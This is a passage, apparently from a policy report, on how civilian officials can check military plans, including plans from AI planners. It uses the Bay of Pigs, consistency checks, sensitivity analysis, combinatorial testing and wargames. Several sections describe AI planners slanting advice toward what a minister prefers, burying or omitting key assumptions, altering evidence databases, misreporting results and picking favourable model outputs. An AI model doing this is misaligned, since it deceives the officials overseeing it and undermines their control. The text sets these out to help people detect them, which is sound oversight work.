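This is the best case for civilian review, but it doesn't show that an untrained official could do the same quickly. Miller and Klinger were full-time defense officials who had the support of a cabinet member. Carnegie Endowment (2020), reviewing Kaplan's book, places their work in the Reagan years, before Cheney arrived. According to GAO, the formal review ran from November 1989 to May 1991, and writing a new SIOP took about 18 months. Checking the plan therefore took about as long as writing one, though with a much smaller team.

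### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

On April 17, 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Within three days, Castro's forces had killed or captured most of them. Ten weeks earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had evaluated a version of the plan that put the landing near the town of Trinidad. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba* prints their memorandum to McNamara, who had been Secretary of Defense for two weeks.

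The Chiefs were good at finding the plan's assumptions. They wrote that ultimate success depended on a sizeable popular uprising or on reinforcements, and that somebody should keep evaluating Cuban support until the final decision. They warned that the air strikes could fail if the CIA had underestimated Cuba's air defenses, for example if the Cubans had jets. They judged that supply would be inadequate against even moderate, determined resistance, since only 18 of the brigade's 826 men had logistics jobs and the shipping left no margin for error. The rifle companies had not practiced landing. The Chiefs had only second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight, so they asked for a team of officers to inspect them.

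In the last of their memorandum's 17 conclusions, the Chiefs gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success." Later histories generally report that the officers responsible for the phrase meant odds of about three to one against, and that civilians took it as mild approval. That mistake was easy to make because the Chiefs had called the prospects for initial military success favorable in the preceding conclusion.

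The CIA's planners used more optimistic terms. Chronologies compiled by the A-Mark Foundation record that in January they rated the likelihood of holding the first beachhead long enough as "very high." The chronologies also record that in March Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, told the White House that the force had a "good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least causing a damaging civil war. "Very high," "good" and "fair" referred to different outcomes, and none of them came with a number. A reviewer could have asked each adviser what would count as success and how many times in 100 the plan would achieve it. If the Chiefs had answered "25," President Kennedy would have known that they expected the plan to fail.

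The Chiefs also explained why the fallback mattered. After first hearing the plan in outline, their staff feared that Castro's army would surround the exiles and that the United States would have to rescue them openly. The detailed plan eased that fear because it allowed the exiles to withdraw from Trinidad into the mountains and join the guerrillas there. The Chiefs therefore concluded that the operation would not necessarily require open American intervention.

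According to the A-Mark Foundation, Bissell presented four options at a White House meeting on March 11. The CIA favored Trinidad, where the beachhead would be next to mountains suited to guerrilla fighting. Kennedy wanted something less conspicuous, so the CIA moved the landing west to the Bay of Pigs, about 80 miles from the same mountains, with swamp in between. The move left the exiles with no realistic place to retreat and removed the Chiefs' reason for thinking that America could stay out. A civilian with a map could have asked where the men would go if they lost the beach. Someone who had traced the February conclusions back to their assumptions would also have seen that the new site required a new evaluation.

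The assumption of an uprising needed the same test. According to a March 16 estimate in the National Archives' *Anti-Castro Resistance in Cuba* (1961), 2,500 to 3,000 people were actively resisting, and a quarter of Cubans would actively support a well-armed force once it had a foothold. In a population of about seven million, a quarter is about 1.75 million people, roughly 600 times the number already resisting. The obvious question was what evidence supported so large an increase.

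Afterwards officials disagreed about whether the plan had assumed an immediate uprising. At the inquiry, Attorney General Robert Kennedy asked why there had been arms for 30,000 men if nobody expected one. Admiral Arleigh Burke replied that the CIA plan had called for enough to arm 5,000, according to a CIA history published by the National Security Archive. The version the Chiefs saw in February had arms for 1,500 volunteers in the first ships. These figures may describe different stages of supply, but a reviewer who had compared them in March would have forced the planners to say how many Cubans they were counting on.

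Some of these questions are easy to ask only in hindsight. The Chiefs' list of Cuban aircraft included no jets, but in April a few armed jet trainers shot down several of the exiles' bombers. The Chiefs had said that jets could defeat the air strikes, but they had no way of their own to find out whether Cuba had any. Secrecy also made it harder to ask outsiders. The Chiefs wanted officers to inspect the exiles only if this wouldn't reveal the plan. Calling the island's harbor authority about the depth of one channel carries the same risk, though an official can reduce it by asking about a dozen ports.

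### Looking for contradictions

A reviewer can find some mistakes without knowing the right answer, by asking the planner related questions and comparing the replies. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this method for AI systems whose decisions people can't judge directly, and tested it on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, forecast that sports records would go up and down, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal history.

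These systems are several generations old, and a newer planner should contradict itself less often. But the rules come from logic, so they apply to a planner of any ability.

| Question to the planner | Question in a separate session | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the neighbor to attack within 30 days? | How likely is it to attack within 90 days? | The second is at least as high |
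| How likely is the brigade to unload in two days? | How likely is it to take longer than two days? | They add up to 1 |
| Which port should the ships try first? | The same question, with the ports' names swapped throughout | The same physical port |

Slightly longer chains can expose contradictions that a reader would probably miss. Suppose the planner gives a 10 percent chance that the neighbor attacks within three months. In other sessions it gives a 20 percent chance that the brigade arrives late, a 40 percent chance of attack if it does, and a 10 percent chance of attack if it arrives on time. The last three figures imply an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, not 0.10, so the four answers can't all be right. The official doesn't know which one is wrong, but can now ask the planner about this specific discrepancy.

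The sessions have to be separate, because a planner that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. The official should also ask one question several times in the same words. If the replies range from 8 to 14 percent, a difference between 10 and 12 percent is not evidence of a real change.

The same approach can test whether the planner slants its recommendations toward what the minister wants. The official tells the planner in one session that the minister prefers to send the brigade by sea, and in another that the minister prefers to send it by air. If the planner recommends whichever option it thinks the minister prefers, the official learns nothing from the recommendation about which option is better. The chatbots that gave in to the War College's examiners might well fail this test.

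Estimates by people can fail simpler checks, such as whether percentages add up to 100. The released text of the March 1961 estimate gives 25 percent of Cubans as supporters and at most 20 percent as opponents, then describes the attitude of "the remaining 65%." With opponents at 20 percent, the total is 110. A typist or scanner may have introduced the error, and it proves nothing about Cuba. But any reader can catch it, and it is a good reason to ask how someone arrived at the 25 percent.

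Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. A planner with an incorrect channel depth of 12 meters will give that depth every time, and a planner trained to avoid contradictions might become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The reviewer's rule can also be wrong. A rule that doubling the escort should never increase expected losses could fail because a larger convoy may be easier for submarines to find, and a superhuman planner might account for that. An apparent contradiction is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation before rejecting the plan.

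### When the planner writes the list

The reviewer starts from a list of assumptions that the planner wrote. A planner seeking approval can leave out the assumption most likely to get the plan rejected if tested, and the reviewer then needs other methods to find it. The planner can also hide that assumption in a long list. An AI system could easily state 300 assumptions, and a reviewer who spent an hour tracing each one would need more than seven working weeks.

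An official can make this harder by first listing the assumptions the plan should state, working only from the mission and a map. The official can also require the planner to rank the ten assumptions whose failure would do the most damage, which at least puts its judgment on record. Some assumptions can be prohibited in advance, as when the Secretary of Defense's nuclear guidance barred planners from assuming perfect communications.

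It is harder to keep the evidence independent of the planner. The officers who evaluated the CIA's exile force in 1961 reasoned independently, but they relied on facts from the CIA, which had planned the operation. They got their information about the force from a single briefing on January 31, and their estimate of Cuba's air defenses also came from the CIA. An AI planner that also maintained a ministry's databases could state an assumption, supply the document that supports it and answer the query meant to confirm it. The ministry would therefore have to keep its port surveys and harbor logs where the planner couldn't alter them.

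Even Miller and Klinger, with all their access, couldn't overturn an estimate that came from the planners' side. The Soviets had 68 interceptors outside Moscow for shooting down incoming warheads, and the guidance required near-certain destruction of the site. Strategic Air Command's intelligence officers estimated that each interceptor would probably stop a warhead, so the plan assigned 69 weapons to the site. The review halved US nuclear requirements but left all 69 weapons in the plan. After the Cold War, Western inspectors found that the interceptors couldn't have stopped any warheads.

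## Changing the assumptions to see what breaks

Miller and Klinger couldn't disprove the estimate that each of the 68 interceptors outside Moscow would stop a warhead, but they could have asked how much the plan depended on it. If every interceptor works, it takes 69 weapons to get one through. If half of them work, it takes 35, and if none do, one is enough. This doubtful estimate could change the total by up to 68 weapons, so it deserved more attention than a figure that could change it by two or three.

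Analysts call this kind of test sensitivity analysis. A reviewer with little time can use it to find which assumptions are worth investigating, though it doesn't show which ones are true.

### Inputs, model and output

A model is a set of rules that turns inputs into an output. In the interceptor example, the input is the number of interceptors that work, the model adds one, and the output is the number of weapons. The model behind a war plan might have hundreds of inputs, such as unloading times and the enemy's strength, and its output might be the expected casualties or the chance of landing on time.

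*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis. Uncertainty analysis estimates how widely the output could vary, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause the variation. An official who learns from an uncertainty analysis that casualties could be anywhere from 50 to 5,000 still doesn't know which assumption to check.

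If changing an input makes a large difference to the output, the reviewer should get better evidence about that input. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the plan may work whatever the input's value, or the model may hardly use the input. For example, a model with no rule about drinking water will predict the same result whether the island's wells are full or dry.

### Why changing one input at a time misleads

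The usual procedure is to set every input to its best estimate, then change one input, note the result, and reset that input before changing the next. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) describes this as the most popular practice in the literature.

Changing one assumption at a time gives a badly wrong answer for the island plan. If the official closes the first port in the model, the ships divert to the second and land. If the official reopens it and closes the second, the ships land at the first. Neither port seems to matter, but the operation fails if both are closed. Having a fallback makes the plan safer, but it also prevents this test from detecting each port's importance.

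The same thing happens with probabilities. With both ports at 0.9, the plan's chance of failure is 0.01. Lowering one port to 0.5 raises that chance to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, an increase of 0.04. An official who added the increases for the two ports would expect a 0.09 chance of failure with both at 0.5, but the true chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Changing one input at a time works when the inputs' effects simply add up, as the weights of vehicles do, but it fails when one input changes the effect of another. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs.

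Experts often fail to explore the combinations of inputs properly. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found this mistake in 42 percent of them. UABDivulga gives a figure of 96 percent for 2014, so the share depends heavily on which papers reviewers count and how. Either figure is high enough that an official shouldn't assume a staff has done the analysis well.

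Saltelli and Annoni used geometry to show how little the method covers. Put each input on a scale from 0 to 1, with the best estimate at 0.5. All the possible combinations of two inputs then form a square, those of three form a cube, and those of k inputs form a k-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. Changing a single input moves the test at most 1/2 from the center. Every test therefore stays inside a ball of radius 1/2, which touches the cube's faces but never reaches its corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. The ball's volume is

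V = π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1)).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With three inputs, V is π/6, or about 0.52. With ten, V is π⁵ / (2¹⁰ × 5!) = 306.02 / 122,880, or about 0.0025, so the ball fills about a quarter of one percent of the space. With the official's 20 conditions, it would fill about one part in 40 million.

These figures overstate the method's coverage, because its tests lie on a few lines through the center and don't fill the ball. But they measure how many combinations are out of reach, not how many failures the method misses. A plan might work almost everywhere outside the ball, and a corner where ten things go wrong together may be too unlikely to worry about. A reviewer can't tell whether either is true from tests near the center.

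### Measuring what comes from combinations

Variance-based methods change all the inputs together and then work out how much of the output's variation each one explains. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If y is the output and x is one input, the input's sensitivity index is

S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y).

E(y | x) is the average output for a given value of x, and V is the variance. An index of 0.7 means that learning the true value of x would, on average, remove 70 percent of the output's variance.

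For the island plan, let y be 1 if the landing fails and 0 if it succeeds. Failure has a probability of 0.01, so V(y) = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The chance of failure is 0.1 if the first port is closed and 0 if it is open. The variance of that chance is 0.1 × 0.1² − 0.01² = 0.0009, so the port's index is 0.0009 / 0.0099, or about 0.09. The second port's index is the same. The ports' individual effects account for 18 percent of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the other 82 percent.

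An official who saw only the two figures of 0.09 might dismiss both ports, so officials should ask for the sum of the indices. A sum well below 1 means that combinations of inputs matter. Analysts can also calculate a total index for each input, which includes every combination that the input is part of. It is 0.91 for each port.

But the indices depend on the planner's probabilities. If each port had a 0.3 chance of being closed instead of 0.1, the simple index would be 0.23. This way of dividing up the variance also assumes that the inputs are independent, which would be wrong if one storm could close both ports.

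### Testing pairs and triples

A reviewer can also test combinations of assumptions directly. A plan with 50 stated assumptions has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples. At one minute each, an official would need about 20 hours for the pairs and 41 eight-hour days for the triples. A computer that took one second per run would finish both in under six hours. A plan with 300 assumptions would have about 4.5 million triples, and the same computer would need 52 days to test them.

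Covering designs reduce the number of runs by changing many inputs at once, so each run tests many pairs. For 50 assumptions that can each be true or false, nine runs are enough to test all four combinations of every pair. In the first run, every assumption is true. Each assumption is then false in a different set of five of the other eight runs. There are 56 such sets, enough for all 50 assumptions. Any two of these sets overlap, so both assumptions in a pair are false together at least once. Because the sets are different but the same size, each assumption in the pair is also false at least once while the other is true.

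These nine runs would be almost useless for a war plan. On average, about 31 of the 50 assumptions are false in each of the last eight runs, and any plan would fail then, so the official would learn nothing about which pair was dangerous. For assumptions that the plan needs, making two or three false at a time and leaving the rest true is better, even though it takes thousands of runs.

Covering designs are more useful for conditions that the plan should handle in any combination, such as the month, the mix of cargo and the choice of port. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. There are 10²⁰ combinations, but one testing tool covers every pair of values in 180 runs, and roughly 20,000 runs may be enough to cover every group of four. *BayesFLo* (2024) describes a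 19-run design for aircraft collision-avoidance software with 12 inputs.

The guarantee such a design provides depends on how the tester divides up the inputs. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests of AI systems that answer questions about images. In the island plan, a planner could combine the two ports into one input called "port conditions", with the settings "normal" and "one port closed". The tests could then cover every pair of settings without ever closing both ports.

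### How many things usually go wrong together

Testing pairs and triples is worthwhile only if a few conditions are enough to trigger most failures. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence on this for software. In 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyze, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of failures, and none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, concludes that all or nearly all software failures involve one to six factors, but that testing those combinations still doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

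One of the cases was NASA's Remote Agent software, which planned operations for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Testing all pairs of input values found more than 80 percent of two types of bug in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. These bugs were mistakes in the program that made the plans, though, not conditions under which a sound plan would fail.

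Some failures in the physical world also need only a few conditions. NIST slides (2023) describe a self-driving car whose sensors missed street signs and pedestrians because of the rain, the car's angle and the direction of the sun. A convoy could miss a minefield for equally simple reasons.

But six isn't an upper limit for war plans, because good planners add fallbacks. The island plan has two ports, so stopping the landing takes two closures. With seven ports it would take seven, and the plan would pass every test of six closures. A useful rule is to test at least one more failure at a time than the task has fallbacks. An enemy can also cause several failures at once.

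The order in which the escort, the ships and the neighbor's submarines arrive could also decide the landing. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences. Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker's *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (2025) addresses this problem. Two runs are enough to test every pair of events in both orders, if the second run reverses the first, but patterns of three or more events take more runs.

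### Searching for the conditions of failure

Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed, starts with a proposed plan and looks for conditions that would make it fail. It suits inputs to which nobody can assign a reliable probability, such as how soon the neighbor will move. Analysts give each input a range, run the plan through many combinations, and look for a short description that fits most failures. Officials then consider whether those conditions are plausible, and the staff looks for changes to the plan that would help.

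Suppose the island plan allows three days at sea. Unloading could take 2 to 6 days, the neighbor could move 5 to 12 days after the planned sailing date, and the ships might have to divert, which would add two days. Counting in whole days, that makes 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 cases. If the brigade has to finish unloading by the day the neighbor moves, the plan fails in 30 of them. The failures are concentrated in the 20 cases where the ships divert and the neighbor moves within eight days. The plan fails in 17 of those, compared with 13 of the other 60.

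An official can understand this result without military training, and can ask intelligence analysts whether the neighbor could move within eight days and whether it might sabotage the first port to force a diversion. The staff can test remedies in the same model. Sailing two days early would reduce the failures from 30 to 13, as long as this didn't make the neighbor move sooner.

The 80 cases aren't equally likely, so 30 failures among them don't mean the plan has a 37.5 percent chance of failing. A planner can also change the count by choosing different ranges. If it assumed the neighbor needed at least eight days to move, the plan would fail in only 7 of 50 cases, but the test would leave out the conditions that most need discussion.

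Larger models have too many combinations to run, so computers have to search selectively. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, tested a guided search that found up to twice as many failures as random sampling on self-driving and robotics tasks. The search combines easy-to-run simulations with a limited number of tests on the target system, because failures in a simulator often don't happen in reality. A ministry could likewise use a model to find a suspicious combination and then rehearse that part of the plan in port.

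### When extra troops lose a battle

A reviewer who tests a few values of an input usually assumes that the values in between give similar results. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) showed that this can be false even in a simple combat model that involves no chance. In that model, adding forces to one side could make the result worse for that side.

*Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models* (Vinyard, 2001), a master's thesis by a Marine Corps major, sets out the rules of the model, which has two sides, Blue and Red. In each time step, Blue loses one soldier for every 2,048 Red soldiers, and Red loses one for every 512 Blue soldiers. Blue calls for 300 reinforcements, which arrive 70 steps later, when Red outnumbers it by four to one or when Blue falls below 80 percent of its initial strength. Blue withdraws if it falls below 70 percent of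 that strength or if Red outnumbers it by ten to one. Red has similar rules with different thresholds.

If Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red begins to win at about 2,800 and keeps winning with any larger force. But if Blue starts with 450, raising Red's force from 700 to 1,800 makes the winner switch back and forth many times. This can happen because, under the rules, a larger Red force pushes Blue toward withdrawal sooner but also makes Blue call for help sooner. The table applies the rules to a Blue force of 450.

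| Red's initial force | Step when Blue calls for help | Step when help is due | Step when Blue would withdraw without help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 143 | 213 | 219 | Help arrives and Blue fights on |
| 1,500 | 128 | 198 | 195 | Blue withdraws and Red wins |
| 1,650 | 65 | 135 | 175 | Help arrives and Blue fights on |

With 1,500 soldiers, Red wins because Blue withdraws three steps before its reinforcements arrive. With 1,650, Red outnumbers Blue four to one much earlier, so Blue's reinforcements arrive with 40 steps to spare. An official who tested only 1,350 and 1,650 would conclude that Red's strength did not affect whether Blue's reinforcements arrived in time.

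A sensible commander wouldn't withdraw just before help arrived, and Vinyard reports that an analyst named Cooper removed the jumps by making each side count its reserves before withdrawing. But the problem extends beyond a few settings and beyond this model. Vinyard varied all 18 of the model's settings and found jumps in 78 of the 144 charts he produced. Dewar and colleagues showed that larger, more complex models can have the problem too.

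Adding randomness to a model can smooth out the jumps. When Vinyard let the loss rates vary randomly, his measure of the jumps fell by a factor of about 10,000 on average. But randomness in other places could make them about 100 times worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, also found that the effect depends on where modelers add randomness and how much they add.

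Many modelers think their models can show which of two options is better, though few claim to predict the exact result of a battle. The journal version of the 1991 report, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), argues that even this comparison works only if adding force never makes the result worse. A planner could exploit the jumps in the model's results to get its recommendation approved. There are 111 possible Red force sizes from 700 to 1,800 in steps of ten, and the planner could report the one that best supported its recommendation.

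Reviewers can ask for results at many nearby values of an assumption. If the better option changes when the enemy's strength changes by 1 percent, they can't rely on the model to choose between the options. The switch may still be important, since real battles can also depend on small differences, such as whether reserves arrive in time. The staff should trace the simulated battle step by step on both sides of the switch to find the cause. Modelers can correct a crude rule, but if the danger is real, the plan needs a larger safety margin.

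### A thousand runs of a supply game

Repeated runs can also expose mistakes in a model's rules. Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, designed *Sinews of War*, a board game in which two fictional forces depend on ports, roads, fuel and ammunition. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times* (Chretien, 2026) describes how he used generative AI to help turn the game into a computer program, then ran 1,000 campaigns in which the program made the decisions for both sides. He wanted to find out whether the rules produced believable results, not to predict a war.

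At first, the campaigns often produced odd results. The program measured supply routes in straight lines, which real convoys can't follow through mountains, and some campaigns ended in artificial stalemates. Chretien traced each odd result to a rule or an assumption, changed it, and ran the campaigns again. But some decisions that looked irrational made sense once he saw the supply problems behind them. He confirmed that supply arrangements mattered greatly in the game, but he learned more from the absurd results than from the win rates.

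A thousand runs are enough to estimate a win rate, but they would all have used the same straight-line routes, and someone had to know that convoys follow roads to notice the error. Chretien had designed the game and spent part of his career on military models. He supplied the operational questions while the AI helped with the code. A civilian might notice a convoy crossing a mountain range on a map, but probably not a fuel consumption rate that was 30 percent too low. If an AI planner had written both the plan and the model, both could contain the same error, and it might go unnoticed. Chretien's account covers one designer's work on his own game, and it doesn't show how many mistakes he missed.

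### What an official can demand

An official who can't run the model can still decide what the planner has to hand over. The most useful item is a list of every input the planner varied, the range it used for each, and every assumption it left fixed. If the neighbor's reaction is among the fixed assumptions, the analysis doesn't show how the plan would do if the neighbor reacted differently.

The official can also ask what share of the possible combinations the planner tested. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes tools for measuring this. In an example from the agency's 2023 slides, four tests of four yes-or-no inputs cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values. The missing five may be harmless, but the official can ask what they are and might learn, for instance, that nobody had tested the plan with both ports closed.

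The planner should describe in plain words the conditions under which the plan fails. If it reports none, the official can tell it to widen the ranges it tests until the plan fails, since every plan fails under some conditions. The official should also require the same tests for the options the staff rejected. Otherwise an option could seem safer just because nobody had looked for its weaknesses.

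Finally, the official can choose some combinations after the planner has submitted its results and have another office run them. Some software makes this easy, such as the supply model in the U.S. Army's *Flow Wars*, which lets users change the supply network and see the results immediately. If the planner had misreported 10 percent of its results, 20 random checks would have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one. Random checks would probably miss a single false result among thousands, so the official should also choose a few combinations that an enemy would try to bring about.

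## Replaying the plan in wargames

In a wargame, a player whose job is to defeat the plan looks for the enemy's most damaging move and changes the attack as the plan unfolds. Varying the plan's inputs won't reveal that move unless somebody thinks of it first.

### How a replay works

Replaying the island plan takes two teams and some umpires. Blue plays the government and has to follow the plan, including its fallbacks. Red plays the neighbor and should include someone who knows the neighbor's forces and didn't help write the plan, since planners tend to give the enemy the moves they have already prepared for.

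On the first turn, Blue loads the ships while Red sends two submarines to sea. The umpires tell each team only what it could really have learned, so Blue hears nothing about the submarines. On the third turn, Red sinks an old freighter in the channel to the first port. Blue diverts to the second port, where the submarines are waiting, and the umpires have to decide how many of the six ships get through.

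This decision is called adjudication, and *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces its methods back two centuries. In the 1820s, umpires of the early *Kriegsspiel* settled each clash with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many had turned to their own judgment because the rules were too slow. The US Naval War College's handbook calls adjudication rigid when it follows fixed rules and free when it relies on expert judgment. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the lead umpire may change. Fixed rules are consistent but don't cover moves their designers didn't foresee. Umpires who use their own judgment can handle any move, but their expectations affect what happens.

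Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whom Epstein cites, argues that the umpire is the dominant player in the game, because the umpire decides what each move achieves and so controls the reality that everyone else sees. A reviewer should therefore find out who chose the umpires, since a planning staff that chose them has partly judged its own plan.

The record should include every move, what each team knew at the time, and every ruling with the reason for it. The final result is often the least useful part. Cohen (2026) points out in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that professional designers generally study how a game unfolds more than how it ends. An official with the full record can go to the turn where the plan succeeded or failed and ask why the umpires thought four ships would get past two submarines.

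### What losses and wins are worth

A single loss can be enough to change a plan. If Red blocks the port with a sunken freighter, the official can ask the harbor authority whether a wreck would close the channel and how long it would take to clear. The umpires may have been wrong, so the loss doesn't prove the plan is bad, but it gives people a specific cause to investigate outside the game.

Wins are worth much less. Suppose the plan has the same chance f of failing in every game. The chance that it wins n games in a row is then (1 − f)ⁿ. A plan that fails 12 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of winning 24 in a row, so 24 straight wins are only moderate evidence that the failure rate is below 12 percent. To support the planner's figure of 0.01 equally well, the plan would have to win

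n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

games without a loss. At two days per game, that would take more than two years of working days.

Even 299 wins would show only that the plan can beat the opponents who played against it. If no Red player thinks of sinking a freighter in the channel, the games will not test the plan against that move, however many are played. The calculation also assumes that the umpires' rulings match what would happen in a war.

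### Nifty Nugget, 1978

In October 1978, the US government tested its plans for reinforcing Europe against a Warsaw Pact attack. The exercise, called Nifty Nugget, involved dozens of military and civilian agencies and was the first since the Second World War to practice mobilization across the whole government. Officials sent the orders and requests that a real mobilization would need, but no army moved. Instead, the people running the exercise told the officials what happened next.

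The plans had passed review on paper, but they failed in the exercise, and the United States and its allies lost the simulated war. The official history of US Transportation Command describes large gaps in understanding between the military and civilian participants. No single agency was responsible for combining everyone's demands for aircraft, ships and trains into one schedule.

Reviewers who check plans separately can miss a conflict between them. One official might approve the island plan because its timetable works if six ships are available. A colleague might approve a plan for evacuating citizens from the neighbor's capital because it works if four ships are available. The evacuation plan's four ships are also among the island plan's six, but neither official learns this until both plans start on the same day.

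Two recommendations followed. The agencies that ran military transport should report directly to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Chiefs should set up an organization to coordinate deployments. The Joint Deployment Agency began work in 1979, and Transportation Command took over its job in 1987.

The exercise's findings about coordination hold even if the simulated defeat was unrealistic. The outcome of the war depended on guesses about how the Soviets would fight, but the confusion among American agencies really happened, because most of the officials in the game would have done the same work in a real war. A game is most convincing when it tests the real people and procedures. Untrained officials can also follow this kind of finding, because it concerns practical matters such as who was responsible for booking trains.

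### The games before Midway, 1942

In early May 1942, the Japanese navy met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse its coming operations, which included an attack on Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. The best-known account comes from Fuchida Mitsuo and Okumiya Masatake, two officers who published *Midway* in English in 1955. In the game, American bombers from the island attacked the Japanese carriers. Okumiya, one of the umpires, rolled dice to determine the result and announced nine hits, which sank the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

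Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who presided, reduced the nine hits to three, which left the *Kaga* sunk and the *Akagi* only slightly damaged. The *Kaga* later returned to the game in time for the next set of invasions. In the real battle on June 4, American aircraft fatally damaged both ships and the other two carriers in the force.

Ugaki had a reasonable argument for the first change, though people often tell this story as a simple case of cheating. Bombers flying high above a moving ship rarely hit it, and in the real battle the land-based planes from Midway didn't hit any of the carriers. Planes from American carriers did the damage. The return of a sunken carrier is harder to defend, because it let the later games continue as if Japan had lost nothing in the attack on Midway. Historians have found serious errors elsewhere in Fuchida's account of the battle.

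According to the same book, Ugaki also asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its own planes were away attacking Midway. The answer was so vague that it suggested there was no plan for this. The game had exposed the weakness, but nobody insisted on a clear answer before the fleet sailed. A month after the games, American carriers caught the Japanese force in much the same position.

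A civilian official reviewing the plan could have dealt with both problems. The official doesn't have to know how accurate bombers are to see that an umpire changed nine hits to three, and can ask for a written reason. Even if the reason is good, the official can tell the planners to show what they would do after losing two carriers. The official can also list the questions players raised during the game and refuse to approve the plan until each has an answer.

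### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham reported the results in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). They based most of the rules on historical data and estimates of how well weapons perform, so that similar moves would get similar results across games. They changed the assumptions between games.

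In most of the games, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan stayed autonomous, but the United States and its allies typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, with most of the aircraft destroyed on the ground. A reviewer would learn more from comparing the games than from the victory and losses that newspapers reported.

When the designers assumed that Taiwan had to fight alone, China won. If American forces joined, they needed the use of bases in Japan and plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles. Taiwan's army had to hold the invaders near the beaches. An official could look into each of these conditions without commanding any forces, for example by asking diplomats what Japan's government would permit or asking the armed forces how many of the missiles they had. The aircraft losses also suggested building stronger shelters and spreading the planes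 across more bases.

The share of wins in the 24 games depended on how many the designers chose to run under favorable and unfavorable assumptions, so winning most of them does not give a probability of victory. The games also left out nuclear weapons, so no result could show what would happen if one side used them. All 24 games used the same rules, so if those rules overstated how often missiles hit ships, all the results would be wrong in the same direction.

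### Combat models on a base of sand

The rules of a wargame are a combat model, whether the umpires apply them with a table or a computer. *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 RAND paper by Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal, argued that the Defense Department was relying more and more on combat models to train officers, plan operations and choose weapons, although many of the models had little support from theory or evidence. It also argued that too few people were doing basic research on how combat works, and that builders of new models often reused assumptions from old ones.

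Testing a combat model is hard because there are so few wars. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but a combat modeler may wait decades for a relevant war, and by then both sides have new weapons. Modelers can adjust a model until it reproduces a past battle, but this proves little when they have many settings to adjust, and even the simple two-sided model that Vinyard studied had 18.

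Analysts now have more data and far more computing power than when the critique was made 35 years ago, but its basic complaint still applies to wargames. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, looked at games presented as analytic, meaning that their designers treat them as controlled experiments. For most of these games, the designers had not adequately measured statistical significance, accounted for biases or run enough games for comparison. Both researchers work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and want more wargaming, so they have no motive to disparage it.

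Some rules in a model are much better supported than others. Navies know how fast their ships sail, and a port can time how long a truck takes to unload, but nobody has comparable measurements of when a tired battalion will retreat or a government will give in. A reviewer can ask the modelers to mark each important rule as a measurement, an estimate from past battles, or a judgment. If the plan wins only because of a rule based on judgment, the official should treat its success as one expert's opinion.

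### AI players

Wargames with human experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun using language models as players. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and expect AI to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, 2026) reports that Thunderforge, the Pentagon program that has put planning agents into two commands, uses such agents both to generate and to wargame courses of action. If a command used the same model for both jobs, the model could easily miss the same danger when playing the enemy that it missed when planning.

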